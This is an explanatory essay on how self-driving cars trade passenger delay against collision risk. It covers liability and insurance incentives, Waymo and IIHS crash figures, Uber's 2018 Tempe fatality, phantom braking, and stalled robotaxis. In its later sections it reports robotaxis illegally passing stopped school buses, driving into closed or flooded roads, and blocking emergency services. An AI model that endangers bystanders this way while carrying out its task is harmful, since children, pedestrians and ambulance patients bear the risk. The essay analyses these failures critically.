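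The field test ran on five rush-hour mornings with more than 150 trained drivers, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The team tried several controllers that week, some based on mathematical models and some on machine learning. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) puts the energy savings around the controlled cars at 15–20%. This is good evidence that a car can help people who never agreed to take part. But because traffic varies from morning to morning, it is hard to say how much each controller contributed. The figure also covers only energy use near the controlled cars and does not measure changes in travel time or safety.

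### Making it pay to count others

A driver who smooths traffic for others also saves some of their own fuel, but a taxi company that slows down for pedestrians loses time and gets nothing from them. It therefore needs another reason to count the risk to pedestrians in its reward function. A legal rule that makes the company pay for harm to them could provide one.

*When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, reviews how economists think about liability for accidents. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the damage it causes. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Besides compensating victims, either rule gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that are worth preventing.

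The next table gives the company's own costs at the crossing, in cents. It assumes that a passenger's lost time costs the company as much as it costs the passenger, perhaps through lower fares.

| What the company pays for | Fast | Middle | Slow | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's time only | 0.0 | 1.7 | 5.6 | Fast |
| Time and all the harm | 10.0 | 5.7 | 7.6 | Middle |
| Time and a quarter of the harm | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.1 | Fast |
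| Time, and harm if faster than middle | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.6 | Middle |
| Time, and harm if faster than slow | 10.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 | Slow |

Strict liability leads to the middle speed as long as the company expects to pay at least 28% of the harm. It may expect to pay less if victims can't prove what happened, settle for small sums or never sue. Di and colleagues therefore want cars to keep detailed records of what they sensed and did, so that a court can reconstruct an accident.

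The last two rows show fault-based liability with two different standards of care. In each, the company chooses the speed the court regards as careful, though when that is the slow speed, the company prefers it by about a tenth of a cent. The rule therefore leads to a good choice of speed only if the court judges speed well. A careful company also pays victims nothing for its remaining accidents, so it has no reason to run fewer trips, even if some of them aren't worth the danger.

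Accidents between two automated vehicles complicate strict liability. Suppose each car suffers $50,000 of damage. If each owner pays for the other's damage, each ends up only $50,000 worse off, although the crash caused $100,000 of damage, so both have too little reason to avoid it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell proposes that owners pay the state instead of each other. Each owner then bears their own loss and a $50,000 payment, which together equal the full damage. Di and colleagues report Shavell's result that this rule gives owners the right incentives for both careful driving and the number of miles driven, but they find the rule somewhat unrealistic. It also seems harsh to injured people, who would not receive the other owner's payment.

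Liability also covers only harm. The people queuing behind the car can't sue over a three-second delay, so a strictly liable company chooses the middle speed even when the fast speed has the lowest total cost. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks small delays to many people should be able to outweigh the risk to a pedestrian.

Insurance turns a rare, very large bill into a regular one, and a company that can lower its premium by driving more carefully has a reason to do so every month. This works only if the insurer can tell that the driving is safer. Over 10 million passes, the fast speed would cause one collision on average and the middle speed 0.4, so an insurer who looked only at claims couldn't tell the two apart. Over a billion passes, the difference would be clear, at about 100 collisions against 40. A new or small fleet will therefore pay much the same premium whichever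 speed it chooses, unless the insurer inspects how its vehicles drive. Insurance also passes on only the costs that the law assigns to the company.

Road pricing could charge the company for the delay it causes. Charging for the time of the five people behind would add 8.3 cents at the middle speed and 27.8 cents at the slow speed. With strict liability as well, the company's costs would match the total for everybody, and it would pick the fast speed. But a practical charge depends on the road and the hour, not on how a car passes one parked van. A $2 charge to enter the city centre is the same at all three speeds, so it may keep some cars at home without changing how the rest drive. A charge for each second of delay would change how they drive, but it would also reward hurrying past crosswalks, so it would be dangerous without full liability for collisions.

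Instead of using prices, a regulator can forbid the fast speed at hidden crosswalks. This protects the pedestrian even when the passenger and the people in the queue are in a hurry. But like the stopping-distance rule under the second view, it slows cars just as much when the street is empty, and a company has no reason to do more than the rule requires where the danger is greater.

Public resistance may matter less than the surveys suggest. Bonnefon and colleagues asked about buying a car that the law required to sacrifice its owner, whereas Di and colleagues expect automated vehicles to arrive mainly as shared fleets. A passenger who hails a taxi for a ten-minute ride doesn't choose its reward function and may never learn what the law requires of it, but the company that runs the taxi does know and will lobby accordingly.

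## What vehicles on public roads show

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs about 4,000 vehicles in US cities and publishes detailed crash figures. On the same page as those figures, Waymo says it checks each new software release against "acceptance criteria" and aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk". This resembles the limit in the second view, but Waymo doesn't give a number for the limit there or state how much delay it would accept for a given reduction in risk.

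We can't learn the missing numbers by watching the cars. A robotaxi that always passes the hidden crosswalk at the middle speed could, like the human driver under the fourth view, be acting on any of a wide range of collision penalties, and that range would be different if the robotaxi misjudges the risks. It could also be following a fixed speed rule, with no collision penalty at all. So when a car on a public road seems too cautious or too hasty, it may have made a bad trade-off or misperceived the scene, or its designers may have left out something that matters.

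### Crash records

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an independent comparison of crash rates, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies must report scratches that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police; 22% met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. The researchers compared this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

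Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026:

| Source | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo | with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

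Some press accounts give a different figure for the first row. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports the IIHS result as roughly 65% fewer crashes "last year". The study's overall result is 68% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its data end in 2024.

The two injury comparisons give almost the same overall reduction, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the underlying rates differ. Waymo's injury rates, for both its own cars and human drivers, are about two and a half times those of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo counts any alleged injury, raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its taxis drive most. In San Francisco, it puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles and the reduction at 90%. Teoh and colleagues, covering a different area and period, put them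 at 1.27 and 76%. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, against 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly above the human rate, but it had only two crashes there.

The human drivers in both comparisons include drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues say that having a lower crash rate than these drivers doesn't make a car "safe". The British standard of a careful and competent driver would be harder to meet than a lower crash rate. Waymo says it compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in its tests before release. It can't make that comparison with crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles attentive, unimpaired people drive.

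Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because there are fewer people who could be hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deploys have also fallen by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

We can't yet tell whether autonomous vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and the company says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. Zipper (2026) concludes in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know, which is fair for deaths but too sceptical about injuries.

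Other companies are much harder to judge because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they don't publish the driverless miles needed to calculate a crash rate. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an outside estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crash once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. That estimate is based on only about 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, and the two rates may not count the same kinds of crash. Understanding Robots describes a series of almost flawless trips with three companies but points out that even 100 good rides provide little evidence about serious crashes, since human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between such crashes.

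### Travel time

Neither comparison measures how long the trips took. A fair test would send robotaxis and human-driven taxis between the same addresses at the same hours, and include the wait for pickup in the trip time. Without such a test, the crash figures can't show how much of Waymo's safety comes from slower driving.

Passengers can also lose time when a car takes a slower route. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways throughout the period Teoh and colleagues studied. Ten miles take 10 minutes at 60 miles per hour and 24 minutes at 25. The 14-minute difference is as much time as a car would lose by passing 280 hidden crosswalks at the middle speed instead of the fast one. Both comparisons also exclude human driving on freeways, so this delay doesn't affect the results.

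A crash rate per mile also doesn't account for trip length. If avoiding freeways makes a trip 20% longer, crashes per trip rise by 20% at the same rate per mile. Robotaxis also drive empty between customers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. That threshold is wrong, because on Waymo's own injury figures it could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train, almost any extra mileage adds crashes.

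### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The car approached at 45 miles per hour, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) case page. The NTSB's final report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

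According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB's findings, the Uber car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other". It didn't predict that she would cross, because she wasn't at a crosswalk, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each new classification made the software treat her as a new object and lose track of her earlier movement.

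Then a feature called action suppression held back the brakes for one second while the car alerted its human operator. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it braked at 6 m/s² over that distance, it would hit the pedestrian at about 24 miles per hour. If it waited one second before braking, it would hit her at about 42 miles per hour.

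Waiting can be reasonable, since a false alarm may clear up within a second. Had the car waited a second after first detecting her, it would still have had about 92 metres, and it needed only about 34 to stop. But a fixed delay is the same length however far away the hazard is. It barely reduces the car's chance of stopping in time when the hazard is distant, but removes almost all of that chance when the hazard is close.

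The crash therefore involved all three kinds of failure. The changing classifications were a perception fault, the designers had left out people who cross outside crosswalks, and the suppressed braking was a trade-off, which Uber made to reduce needless stops rather than to shorten trips. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the preliminary report, in which Uber said it disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber first said that the system wasn't designed to alert the operator, but later accounts describe a one-second delay with an alert. The same article cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who wrote that more cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often and makes passengers less comfortable. He also reported that Uber was hurrying to carry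 paying passengers by the end of the year.

### Braking for nothing

Uber's engineers were right that false alarms do harm. TechCrunch obtained records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration about test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that one driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. The records are incomplete because employers don't have to report every injury. The records also omit the miles driven, so an injury rate can't be calculated from them.

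Many of these stops look like perception faults. Engadget says phantom debris was often the cause, and Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. A shutdown doesn't involve weighing delay against risk, but braking for phantom debris might, because the software needs a threshold for how certain a detection must be before the car brakes.

Suppose a needless emergency stop does $100 of harm on average, through jolted passengers and an occasional rear-end collision, while a collision that braking would prevent does $1 million of harm. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. When the chance is just above that, nearly every stop will be a false alarm, even though the car is making the right choice each time. Frequent false alarms therefore don't prove that a company has weighed the two harms badly.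 Better perception would reduce both needless stops and missed pedestrians, whereas changing the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

When an autonomous vehicle brakes suddenly, the people behind it bear part of the risk. In 2024, federal investigators opened a case on Zoox after two reports of motorcycles running into the back of vehicles that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). If Waymo's safety came mainly from stopping more abruptly than people do, other drivers would probably run into its cars more often. Teoh and colleagues found that they did so 40% less often, although the result rests on 13 crashes and could be chance. By Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear crashes with an injury are down by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The smaller reduction could mean that Waymo's braking surprises the drivers behind, or only that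 a careful car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit.

### Stopped in the road

When a robotaxi can't handle a situation, it can stop, which usually protects its passengers but may block other road users. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road, and mentions similar jams in San Antonio, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Atlanta. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, lists disruption of traffic and emergency services in San Francisco and Dallas.

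When an autonomous car stops and blocks traffic, the original fault may lie in the software or the power supply. But staying put while a queue builds up suggests that the car's reward leaves out delay to other people, or gives it too little weight. If a stopped car holds up 50 people for ten minutes, they lose more than eight hours in total, and rewards for a single car usually don't count that time.

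If the reward counted everyone's time at $20 an hour, delaying an ambulance by a minute would cost only 33 cents for each person in the ambulance, even though the patient might die as a result. The designer has to treat the delay as a risk of harm, or require the car to clear the way.

Crash statistics don't capture this harm either, because a patient who dies when an ambulance comes late isn't the victim of a crash. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo, but not those in which two other vehicles collide while avoiding it. Police data on human drivers also leave out crashes of the second kind.

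### School buses and closed roads

Federal regulators have been investigating many cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, according to Tech Brew. To an observer, this looks like haste, because the car saves perhaps 20 seconds and endangers children who may be crossing.

It may still be a perception fault, if the software failed to recognise the bus or its signals. Anyone with the logs could settle this by checking whether the car had identified a stopped school bus before passing it. If it had, its planner either lacked the rule or gave something else more weight.

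A sensible price on collisions wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Twenty seconds are worth 11 cents, so a car that prices a collision at $1 million would pass whenever it estimated the risk of one at less than 11 in 100 million. It might pass on a street that looks empty, even though the law still requires it to wait. A fixed rule has a clear advantage here because it also protects a child the car hasn't detected.

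The recalls for closed and flooded roads are easier to interpret. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Earlier in the year, Waymo recalled cars after several taxis drove into flooded streets, and in July Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke, according to Engadget. A longer route would have delayed the passengers, but there is no sign that the software weighed that delay against the danger. It more likely failed to recognise that the road was unusable.

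A collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo struck a child near a school and caused minor injuries, is closer to the crossing example. Tech Brew reports that the company said its car braked faster than a human driver likely would have. Even if this is correct, it concerns how the car reacted after detecting the child. The trade-off between delay and risk lies in how fast the car approached the school, and quick braking doesn't show that it approached slowly enough.

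### Changes of driving style

Comparing two settings of the same software would reveal more about the trade-off between safety and travel time than comparing a robotaxi with human drivers, because perception would stay the same. Tesla's selectable driving profiles and Waymo's reported move towards more assertive driving could provide such a comparison if either company published miles, trip times and crashes for each setting on similar roads. Suppose an assertive setting saved 10 seconds a mile and caused one more collision per million miles. It would save about 2,800 hours per additional collision, worth about $56,000 at $20 an hour. If a collision cost more than that, the time saved would not justify the setting.

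Drivers who choose an assertive profile may use it on different roads or watch the car less closely, which makes it hard to isolate the profile's effect on safety. Assigning profiles at random would solve this, but it would expose some people outside the car to more danger for the sake of an experiment. An assertive style may also be safer in some situations, since other drivers can find a hesitant car hard to predict.

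### How much delay the safety record could justify

Even without data on trip times, one can calculate how much slower a robotaxi could be before the lost time outweighed the injuries it prevents. Waymo reports 0.20 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, and 2.90 fewer with a lesser injury. At the values van Benthem used, $319,000 and $78,000 respectively, these reductions are worth about $290,000 per million miles, or 29 cents a mile. If time is worth $20 an hour, that equals about 52 seconds of delay per mile for one passenger.

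This allowance is generous. Driving at 35 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 25 saves at most 41 seconds a mile. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the limit, and on this estimate, trading time for safety would still be worthwhile even if its passengers lost all 41 seconds.

The estimate depends heavily on the lesser injuries, many of which may be minor complaints. If they are valued at a quarter as much, the justified delay falls from 52 seconds to about 22. With the original values, it falls to less than 9 seconds if the car holds up five single-occupant cars behind it for the whole trip. The injury values are in 2006 dollars and don't count deaths separately, so more complete values would justify a longer delay.

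The allowance concerns Waymo's whole advantage over human drivers and doesn't show that the company should slow its cars further. In 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was already stationary. They thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10. Preventing all 10 would have lowered the crash rate from 1.28 to 1.08 per million miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later serious crashes and similarly concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. A lower speed could still help in some crashes that other people cause, for example by giving the car more time to stop when somebody runs a red light.

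Much of Waymo's safety advantage over the average driver probably didn't require longer trips, because it comes from a computer not drinking or looking at a phone. Safety and travel time still conflict at places like the hidden crosswalk, where even a perfectly attentive driver can't see whether someone is behind the van. It's hard to tell from average crash rates whether the cars slow down enough there, because an extra risk of a few in 100 million is too small to notice among the other crashes.
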